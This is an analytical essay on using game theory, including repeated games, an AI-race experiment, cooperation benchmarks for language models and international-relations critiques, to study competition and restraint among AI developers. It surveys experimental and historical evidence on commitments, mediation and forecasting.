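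Other benchmarks suggest that the problem isn't confined to small models. *CoopEval* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.2, also found that cooperation in repeated games did not vary with the probability of another round. In a repeated trust game in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), that probability had an irregular effect. Most models earned the most per round when games lasted about 13 rounds on average, and longer games helped some models and hurt others. A developer who wants to know how a model treats long-term partners would have to test it with such partners, because the formula for δ is a poor guide to its behavior.

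### How quickly a rival can respond

Two games can have the same payoffs and total length but differ in how often the players can react. Friedman and Oprea paired students anonymously for 60-second periods, with R = 10, S = 0, T = 14 or 18, and P = 4 or 8. They varied how often the students could change their choices.

| Opportunities to choose in 60 seconds | Median rate of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
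| One | 0% |
| Eight | 25% |
| Continuous | 89% |

Everyone could see when the minute would end, so reasoning backwards from the last round predicts constant defection in all three versions. With continuous choice, the median pair instead reached full cooperation within five seconds and kept cooperating until the last few seconds. Even with the highest temptation and the mildest punishment (T = 18, P = 8), the median cooperation rate was 81%.

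When players react quickly, defecting early gains them almost nothing. Let τ be the time a player needs to react, as a fraction of the minute. Suppose a player cooperates until its rival defects, when it would have done best to defect just before the rival. The player misses the extra T − R for a time τ and then gets 0 instead of P for another τ, so it loses (T + P − R)τ in total. With T = 18 and P = 4, the loss is 12τ. The students typically answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds, or 1% of the minute, so the loss is roughly 0.12, compared with a payoff of 10 for full cooperation. With eight turns, τ is one eighth and the loss is 1.5.

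A player who defects far too early loses much more, because it then gets 4 instead of 10 for most of the minute. A player who doesn't know when its rival will defect therefore has little to lose by waiting. Friedman and Oprea tested this explanation by dividing the minute into 2 to 60 turns. Cooperation never took hold with 2 or 4 turns. It then rose almost in proportion as the turns got shorter, and with 60 turns it came close to the rate in continuous play.

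Deployment conflicts differ greatly in how quickly each side can respond to the other. AI agents that set prices can respond to one another within seconds, while a developer may need months to find out that a rival has resumed training. Both conflicts could have the same payoff table. Quick responses can also harm people outside the conflict. Friedman and Oprea describe a computer system that let airlines monitor and match one another's fares. According to the US Department of Justice, it helped the airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

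### A race in which the risk accumulates

All these games have the same payoffs in every round, and none starts from Deadlock. Repeating a Deadlock cannot sustain mutual cooperation, because each player can guarantee itself P, which is more than R. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is then above 1, so δ cannot reach it. But a series of Deadlocks can add up to a dilemma if the consequences of the players' choices accumulate.

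Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built such a game. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. With Unsafe as defection, the round payoffs were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. These payoffs make the round a Deadlock game, with a δ threshold of 3.5.

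Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or each got 50 if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

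If both companies always choose Safe, each expects half the prize (50) plus 1 for each of nine rounds, or 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 50 plus 2 for each of nine rounds, or 68, multiplied by (1 − maximum risk). They are therefore better off both choosing Safe than both choosing Unsafe only when the maximum risk is above 9/68, or about 13%. If one always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the Unsafe company expects 121.6 × (1 − maximum risk) and the Safe company expects 5.4.

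| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Ranking over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |

Joint safety is unstable at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. It looks stable in the table only because the table leaves out plans that choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. In a nine-round race against a company that is always Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries a 6.7% risk of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 103, compared with 59 for staying Safe. At 90%, the payoff is about 99. The players therefore face a dilemma in the 60% and 90% groups, but not in the 10% group.

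Restraint lasts only if it is conditional. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other starting Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start Safe and then copy. At 10% and 60%, both play Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium.

### What people did in the race

The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe in 56.4% of decisions at 90% and 55.8% at 60%, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a lower rate at 90%. They had also expected participants' general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

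The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate is significantly higher than in the other groups, but the difference is not significant in regressions that account for partners' influence on each other. Either way, Unsafe choices fell by only about 8 percentage points from a race in which joint safety was slightly worse for both companies to one in which it was worth almost nine times as much.

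Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one regression. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent retaliation may have come from pairs in which both people favoured Unsafe from the start.

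The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round where both companies chose Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The difference was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out people's first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

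Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The setback affected only companies that won or tied, but a serious AI accident could also harm the loser and the public.

A tester who used only the round payoffs would have diagnosed Deadlock in all three groups and concluded that the companies had nothing to gain from joint restraint. That conclusion is correct at 10%, but at 60% joint restraint more than doubles each company's expected payoff, from 27.2 to 59. The stage game doesn't contain the conflict that Cobben and colleagues expect to find there, because the prize and the setback arrive only at the end.

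Putting the whole race into one table would correct the ranking but hide the single Unsafe move that beats a Safe rival. The tester also couldn't distinguish a company that is always Safe from one that starts Safe and then copies its rival, because the two behave differently only after the rival has chosen Unsafe.

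## Communication, promises and enforcement

In most of the games so far, the players choose without communicating. Real developers announce plans, sign commitments, let in outside inspectors and pay one another, and each of these changes a matrix game in a different way.

| Addition | Effect on the game |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk: messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one | The payoffs stay the same, but a player may revise its guess about what the other will do |
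| Binding commitment | A player gives up an action or faces a penalty for taking it |
| Side payments | Part of one player's payoff goes to the other, depending on what they do |
| Mediation | A third party recommends actions, or chooses for any player that lets it |

### Changing the game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, talk alone cannot help two self-interested developers, A and B, because continuing is dominant whatever they promise. A binding commitment by A alone doesn't help either, since B will continue and leave A with a payoff of 1. But if both accept a penalty of 2 for continuing, T falls to 2 and P to 0, and pausing becomes dominant. Any penalty above 1, the gain from continuing, would be enough if it were certain. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be above 2.

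Side payments can have the same effect. Suppose each developer agrees to pay the other 1.5 for pausing. If both pause, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If only one pauses, it gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the other gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Each developer now does better by pausing, whether its rival pauses (3 rather than 2.5) or continues (2.5 rather than 2). Unlike a fine, a side payment leaves the pair's total unchanged, but it requires a means of payment that both developers value.

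A mediator can give each developer a third action, delegating its choice to the mediator. For example, the mediator could announce that it will choose to pause for both developers if both delegate, and to continue for a developer that delegates alone.

| | B delegates | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A pauses** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

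Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other developer also delegates. But both developers continuing is still an equilibrium, so the mediator makes cooperation safe but does not guarantee it.

A mediator that only gives advice can also be useful. In Battle of the Sexes, it could toss a coin and tell both players which choice to make, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, doubt that two people talking would agree on such a fair arrangement, because each would argue for the choice they prefer.

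### A promise that carries no information

Talk seems more likely to help in a Stag Hunt, where each developer wants to pause if the other will. But the game theorist Robert Aumann devised a version of the game in which talk may not help.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer should pause in this game only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will, so a believable promise would be valuable. Suppose A promises to pause. If A means it, A wants B to pause too, because A then gets 9 rather than 0. If A secretly plans to continue, it still wants B to pause, because it gets 8 rather than 7. A would make the same promise in both cases, so B learns nothing from it.

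Farrell and Rabin use two tests for a message about intentions. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In Aumann's game, it is self-committing but not self-signalling. An announcement in Battle of the Sexes passes both, but it achieves little if both players speak at once and announce different choices.

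Aumann's argument requires T, the payoff for continuing while the rival pauses, to be higher than P, the payoff when both continue, as 8 is higher than 7. The template that Cobben and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 for writing Stag Hunts reverses this order, with R > P > T > S. A player that plans to continue then prefers its rival to continue too, so it has no reason to promise a pause. Scenarios that follow this template therefore cannot test whether a model recognizes a self-serving promise.

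### How people respond to promises

Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument strong but suspected that talk would often work anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, using Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. The students played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In some sessions, one member of each pair first sent the other a note stating the sender's intended action.

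Both players cooperated in 17% of pairings without notes and 86% with them. Senders promised to cooperate 99% of the time and kept 89% of those promises. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that 18 students played as a comparison, 79% of notes promised cooperation, but both players cooperated only 2% of the time.

The order of the message and the choice also mattered. In a slightly less risky Stag Hunt, both players cooperated in 88% of pairings when the sender wrote the note before choosing, and in 38% when the sender had to choose first. The payoff table was the same in both cases, and Aumann's reasoning applies equally to them. Charness also reports weaker results from an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. People made the cooperative choice 42% of the time with messages and 19% without.

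*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication had a large average effect, raising cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. AI agents usually exchange text, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, if human results apply to them at all. *Institutions and cooperation*, a newer and much larger meta-analysis, compared nine features of Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games and found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) increased cooperation most.

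These averages include games in which talk should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin point to evidence that many people treat a Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes as a coordination game, wanting to cooperate as long as the other person does. The money payoffs in the table then form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players' own rankings of the outcomes form a Stag Hunt, so the table misrepresents their preferences. The broken promises in Barcelona suggest that not everyone has these preferences, or that an anonymous note creates little sense of obligation.

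### Agreements that exist only in a prompt

Cobben and colleagues tried to improve AI models' choices with five mechanisms. They gave six models all 1,535 scenarios and added a short text to each. Each model read that something like an exchange of messages or a signed agreement had taken place, but the models did not communicate or agree to anything themselves. In the table, X is a player's part in a good joint outcome, such as swerving in Chicken.

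| Mechanism | What the added text told the player |
|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it intends to do X |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other party to X |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you do X |
| Penalties | Both parties have signed a contract, and you will pay heavily if you don't do X |
| Side payment | The other party will pay you a substantial sum to do X |

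Without any added text, these models reached the socially optimal outcome 62% of the time. Of the five added texts, the mediator text raised that rate the most, by 31 percentage points, and the contract text raised it the least, by 3.

This is weak evidence that mediation works better than contracts. The mediator text names the action that leads to a good outcome and, in some versions, adds that it balances the organisation's interests with "systemic stability". A model that follows any confident advice would improve just as much. A tester could check this by having the mediator recommend the harmful action. The contract text binds only the other party, so it gives a self-interested model no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The penalties text, which binds both sides, is closer to an ordinary contract.

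In Chicken, two of the mechanisms increased mutual crashes, from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Each player read that the other would swerve, so both often went straight. This could happen with messages outside the game, because both parties can break their promises, but enforceable contracts to swerve would have stopped both players from going straight. The 38% therefore measures how models respond to a false assurance, not how they behave under contracts.

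### Models that write their own terms

In *CoopEval*, the mechanisms were part of the game. Six models played four social dilemmas against one another, under instructions to maximise their own points:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense.

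Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, and it cooperated less in the public goods game.

The researchers then added repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts. Under reputation, players changed partners but saw a record of each new partner's past choices. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed terms and voted on all the proposals. The winning mediator chose moves for any player that delegated to it. The winning contract set side payments and took effect only if the players accepted it. The scores below run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

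| Mechanism | All models equally common | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners shown | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. The differences between repetition, mediation and contracts almost disappear there, so weaker models caused much of the gap. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have served them well. The margins of error for contracts and mediation also overlap, as do those for mediation and repetition.

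Theory does not predict this ranking. The researchers prove that every mechanism in the table except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation among rational players under suitable conditions. They also note that universal defection is still an equilibrium. The models added the ability to find and recognise good terms. In 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contracts they proposed made cooperation the best choice whatever the other players did. In the trust game, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in only 50% to 67% of cases.

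These contracts, which software carried out, covered a few actions that everyone already knew. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave models more to negotiate about. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Each player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over.

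In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but the promises were not binding. On average, the six models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the models bargain over a contract before the first move. When another model turned the agreed terms into code that transferred chips automatically, the players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The models that had done worst gained the most. Qwen-3-30B rose from 52% to 82%, while Llama Maverick, already at 97%, did not improve.

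Contracts for side payments barely helped, with a joint reward of 78%, although side payments had performed best in *CoopEval*. These contracts paid a player when its partner reached the goal, which gave both a reason to help. But the contracts did not specify who would pay for which step, so the players still relied on promises, 30% of which they broke.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, contracts written in ordinary language did worse than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of games with a written contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one. Players with a written contract made about half as many further deals, often explaining that the contract made them unnecessary. But most contracts were incomplete, and the players needed those extra deals to finish. Misjudged moves are an unlikely cause, since a judge model decided whether each move fell under the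 written contract, and a check of 1,155 moves it approved found only three errors. The written contracts also did not cover fewer squares.

The study shows that the form of an agreement can determine whether it helps, even when the interests behind it stay the same. It used small or older models, each playing against a copy of itself, and most ran only once per board, so it does not show how current models would negotiate with rivals.

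### What a payoff table leaves out

A matrix can represent an agreement once its terms are known and the players expect someone to enforce them. A fine lowers the payoffs for defection, a side payment moves value between the players, and a mediator adds a row and a column. For a pause in AI development, the analyst would also need to know how likely inspectors are to detect a hidden training run and whether both developers agree on that probability.

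Players also negotiate partly to find out what the other side wants, which has to be known before anyone can draw up the payoff table. In an extra test with GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues varied whether the players could see each other's position, chips and best route. On boards where only one player needed help, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when it could see this information and 5.1 when it could not. Players who receive a complete payoff table have this information from the start.

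Negotiation also involves inventing options. The board has 14 coloured squares, and a contract can cover any combination of them, so the rules allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different agreements, which a large enough table could list. Two developers have no such list, and might think of sharing test results, delaying only one kind of model or appointing a joint inspector. An analyst who offers them only "pause" and "continue" removes those solutions. Farrell and Rabin similarly argue that a couple with the payoffs in Battle of the Sexes would normally talk, and that forbidding this removes most of what happens in such situations.

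The parties may also disagree about what they agreed to. Suppose a developer promises not to train a more powerful model and then improves an existing one. Its rival may call this a breach while the developer sincerely denies it. A matrix has one cell for keeping the agreement and another for breaking it, so the analyst has to settle the dispute before filling in the payoffs.

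## What international relations scholars object to in stylized games

Political scientists faced the problem of defining a breach long before AI developers did. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a set of principles for easing Cold War tension, but they disagreed markedly about what would count as defection. Oye gives this example in an essay that otherwise defends small games and that introduced a 1985 collection applying them to arms races, trade wars and debt crises.

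### How small games explain cooperation

In Oye's scheme, cooperation depends on the payoffs, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players. States can try to change each of these, but their methods have limits.

| | What states can do | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Station troops on an ally's frontier, so that abandoning the ally would cost more | The state is more exposed if the ally lets it down |
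| Future dealings | Split one large exchange, such as a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion, into many small ones | Repetition works this way only if each round leaves later payoffs much the same |
| Number of players | Make a deal with a few countries instead of all of them | The gains are usually smaller, and excluded countries may undermine the deal |

Repetition can also make cooperation harder. In repeated Chicken, a driver may refuse to swerve now to make the other driver swerve next time.

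### Anarchy or ambition

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the lack of anyone to enforce an agreement can lead players into a conflict that neither wants. Scholars had used the two games to argue that much international conflict comes from this lack of enforcement, which they call anarchy, rather than from aggressive governments. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, objected that the two games are usually inadequate models of the problem.

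If Wagner is right, the argument about anarchy loses much of its support, because two states in a Deadlock would be in conflict even if someone could enforce their agreements.

A payoff table can also misrepresent timing. Wagner showed that players can cooperate in a single play of a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma if they have to make an indefinite sequence of moves. Suppose that A and B have both paused, with the usual payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If A resumes training and B can respond before A gains any lead, A never gets the 4. A can only choose between 3 for keeping the pause and 2 for both sides training, so it keeps the pause. If B finds out only after A has won, the original table applies.

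Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, called Wagner's critique useful but thought Wagner had also taken too much for granted. A modeller who lets a player make its cooperation conditional on a rival's current move is assuming that the player can either predict that move or recover from it before the payoffs arrive. Snidal preferred repeated games, which make the timing of each decision clearer.

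Oye responded to Wagner by asking the contributors to the collection to pay close attention to payoffs, including those of Harmony (another name for No Conflict). Just as Wagner advised analysts to suspect Deadlock, an analyst who sees cooperation should first check whether anyone had a reason to defect. A developer that tests its models thoroughly because customers demand it has not resisted a temptation to defect. A tester who took this for a cooperative disposition could be surprised if the developer tested less once customers lost interest.

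### Where the payoffs come from

Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, objected that game-theoretic work on cooperation takes preferences as given. It does not establish how often states really face a Prisoner's Dilemma, or how their preferences form and change. If leaders' beliefs, perceptions and values determine how they rank the outcomes, much of the explanation for a conflict lies outside the game.

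Oye accepts that preferences can change. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, for example, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each could destroy the other in return. If the lesson had changed how Soviet leaders ranked the outcomes, the two countries would have been in a different game. In Oye's account, causes such as ideology or domestic politics affect cooperation through the payoffs. This answers part of Jervis's objection, but scholars still have to use history to explain the preferences.

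Another common complaint is that game theory treats each state as a single rational actor. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, replies that the modeller chooses the players and their motives. One model of the Cold War had six players: the governments, electorates and military-industrial complexes of the two superpowers. The players in a model of the Vietnam War were North Vietnam, President Johnson and the American public. In O'Neill's own model of nuclear escalation, the players acted from anger and fear. Game theory can therefore represent divided or emotional governments, but an analyst with more models to choose from also needs more evidence about the parties.

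If an analyst infers the parties' preferences from what they did in the conflict, the resulting game will always match their behaviour, so it explains nothing. Snidal points to a similar criticism of theories of voting that explain turnout by assuming people have a taste for doing their duty as citizens. A better method is to start with a general assumption, such as that candidates want votes, and derive predictions that could prove false. An analyst of the AI race could assume that developers want market share, work out how they would respond to a rival's pause, and then check whether they respond that way.

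Jervis also found the terms "cooperation" and "defection" problematic. Oye concedes that they are much clearer in the stories behind the games than in world politics. A prisoner knows whether the other one confessed, but the United States and the European Community could not agree on whether some domestic policies were export subsidies. A strategy of copying the other side's last move can start a conflict if each side retaliates against what the other considers normal behaviour.

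Governments can reduce this ambiguity by agreeing on definitions. NATO members and Japan, for example, kept a common list of goods and technologies that they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so everyone knew which exports broke the agreement. Developers could similarly agree on a limit for the computing power used in training.

### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that scholars struggle to find the right two-by-two game for a conflict partly because such games are bad models of the problem leaders face. Governments first face a bargaining problem, because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty and they disagree about which is best. They then face an enforcement problem, because they usually have some incentive to break the treaty they chose.

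Earlier scholars had classed each agreement as either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination problem. Arthur Stein, for instance, put the arms limitation talks in the first group and conventions on radio and air traffic in the second. Fearon thinks most attempts at cooperation involve both bargaining over terms and enforcing them. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a reasonable model of enforcement, but no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. Battle of the Sexes and Chicken include the disagreement over terms but leave out the offers and counter-offers, the delays, and the bluffing that is possible when neither side knows the least the other would accept.

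The two problems also respond differently to a longer future. Suppose that A and B could slow down in either of two ways. One gives A 4 and B 2 each year, and the other gives A 2 and B 4. Without an agreement, each gets 1. A party that breaks the agreement gets 6 for one year, after which both race and get 1 a year. As before, δ is the weight that each party gives to the next year. The party with the worse terms will keep the agreement if

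2/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.8.

Before they reach an agreement, suppose that B offers A the worse terms. A can accept, or it can refuse for a year and hope that B gives way. If B gives way with probability p, and A otherwise accepts the original offer a year later, refusing is better when

1 + δ(2 + 2p)/(1 − δ) > 2/(1 − δ), which simplifies to p > (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| δ | Does the party with the worse terms keep the agreement? | Chance of better terms that makes a year's delay worthwhile |
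|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Above 50% |
| 0.8 | Yes, just | Above 12.5% |
| 0.95 | Yes | Above 2.6% |

A longer future makes the agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each developer would benefit from better terms for longer. Two patient developers may therefore both hold out for them. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

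Fearon notes that Snidal, who defended small games, had suggested that a longer future could make states care more about the terms of an agreement, but thought the stability of coordination would usually matter more. Fearon still finds a use for small games, keeping the Prisoner's Dilemma as the enforcement phase of his model. A few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, largely enforce themselves, so a coordination game may be enough to model them.

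Most disputes over AI are unlikely to be as simple as a matrix game. A tester who offers a model the choice to "pause" has already decided how long the pause lasts, what it covers and who gives up most. A model could choose to pause in every game but, if it had to negotiate those terms, hold out for better ones so long that no pause ever began.

### Metaphors, models and theories

How closely a game must match a conflict depends on its purpose. Snidal distinguishes between using games as metaphors, analogies, models and theories.

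- A metaphor has only loose rules about which part of the game stands for which part of the world. Mathematics does not necessarily make them any tighter. Snidal's example is an attempt to describe arms rivalry with the equations for the motion of a spring, which was sophisticated but led nowhere.
- An analogy has more definite correspondences, as when a scholar compares the great powers to the few large firms that dominate a market.
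- A model has a logical structure that keeps its assumptions and conclusions consistent and can produce results that the modeller did not expect.
- A theory explains what the parts of a model represent. One model can serve two theories. Robert Axelrod's work on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, for instance, can describe rational players who plan ahead or strategies that spread because they succeed.

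Kristjan Port's comparison of AI developers to prisoners is a metaphor or a loose analogy, while the payoff table for A and B is a model. To turn the table into a theory of the AI race, an analyst would have to explain what counts as pausing and why developers rank the outcomes as they do.

Snidal argues that accurate predictions are not enough for someone who also wants to explain what states do. He is replying to the economist Milton Friedman, who held that a model's assumptions need not be realistic as long as people act as if they were true. Accurate predictions are also not enough for someone who wants to change what states do, because games that predict the same behaviour, such as Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma, can require different remedies.

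People often mistake metaphors for models. Game theory is commonly believed to have shaped American nuclear strategy in the 1940s and 1950s, but O'Neill found hardly any strategic writing from the period that used it. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelves, but that the pages discussing game theory could be counted on one hand. Even Chicken began as a metaphor, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare in 1957. The payoff table appeared only in 1965, in work by Anatol Rapoport.

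### Whether the models have been tested

By the 1990s, political scientists were building far more elaborate models. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) asked what these had contributed to the study of war and security, judging them by their consistency, originality and agreement with evidence. Mathematics had helped with consistency. Robert Powell, for example, had used a formal model to show that the more determined state does not always prevail in a nuclear crisis. But Walt found few original ideas and even less testing. Of 89 articles with formal models in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998, only 35 contained systematic evidence.

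Walt also criticized some of the tests. In *War and Reason*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman tested a model with eight possible outcomes on 707 pairs of European states. For most of their hypotheses, they checked only whether the model was right about one outcome, such as the second state acquiescing. In 442 cases, the model did not predict that outcome and it did not happen. The test counted all of these as successes, including any in which the model had predicted negotiation and the states had gone to war.

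The book's case studies also had problems. According to the model, France would back down in its 1898 confrontation with Britain at Fashoda, in Sudan, only if it preferred retreat to war. The book's only direct evidence of French preferences was a statement by the foreign minister that war was better than national dishonour. Walt acknowledges that the minister may have been bluffing, but in that case the statement cannot confirm the model either.

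Powell and several other formal theorists published replies to Walt later that year. Powell argued that models and evidence develop together over many studies, so a single article need not supply both. The history of one of Fearon's models partly supports this. In 1994, Fearon proposed that leaders who back down in a public crisis lose political support at home, and that this makes threats from democracies more believable. His article offered anecdotes and cited earlier statistical work, but did not test the model directly. Two years later, Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart published a statistical test that supported some of its predictions. A count of articles that contain their own evidence would not show that Fearon's model was later tested.

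Walt also cites that test but gives apparent counterexamples. In 1968, North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* and the United States gave in to its demands, although American leaders probably had more to fear from public opinion than North Korea's leaders did. It was therefore unclear how well the model worked, even after some testing.

Walt's count also does not compare formal models with other methods, so it cannot show that historians or statisticians test their theories more often. It leaves out work that uses the Prisoner's Dilemma only as an illustration. Such work is in a weaker position than the models Walt criticised, because an illustration makes no precise prediction that evidence could contradict.

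### Forecasting real conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether game theorists are better at predicting what happens in real conflicts. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), participants read about a past conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some were game theorists, who could use any method. Others, mostly students, relied on unaided judgement. The rest, also mostly students, acted out the dispute in groups, playing the people involved, usually for an hour or less. The decision each of these groups reached served as its forecast.

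Green emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 made forecasts. Across six conflicts, their forecasts were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgement and 64% for role-playing. Their lead over unaided judgement came mainly from one case, in which a drug company's board made a decision without an opponent present. On the other five conflicts, game theorists were right 28% of the time and unaided judges 27%.

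Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left out the drug company and added three conflicts. In one, from 1975, Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries were massing troops. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would go to war, bomb the dam or get more water peacefully. In the actual dispute, Syria released more water.

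| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
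| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Euphrates dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Game theorists did no better on average than novices, and role-players did best in every conflict. When Green took the most common forecast from each group, role-players were right on seven of the eight conflicts and game theorists on three. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each group would be, and they expected game theorists to do better than role-players, with median guesses of 50% and 40%.

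Critics of the 2002 study suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others, so Green looked for kinds that game theorists had previously tried to predict. Game theorists averaged 39% on the three new conflicts, compared with 26% on the earlier five under slightly revised scoring, but role-players averaged 63% on the same three. Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and game theorists may predict other kinds better.

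A more serious limitation is that the game theorists do not seem to have built formal models. Green had defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, so the study tested their judgement rather than the predictions of particular games. The game theorists were unpaid, and most of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes, although those that took longer were no more accurate. Ten of those who declined to take part said that game theory was unsuitable for these problems or that the descriptions contained too little information.

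In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a comment on the first study, Armstrong (2002) argued that the study's biases favoured game theory, so the advantage of role-playing was probably larger than it appeared. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, having supplied much of the earlier role-playing data.

Other experts also did badly. Green and Armstrong, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices. Experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% accuracy for forecasters who made structured comparisons with similar past conflicts. Predicting a conflict from a written description may be hard without a suitable method, whether or not the forecaster knows game theory.

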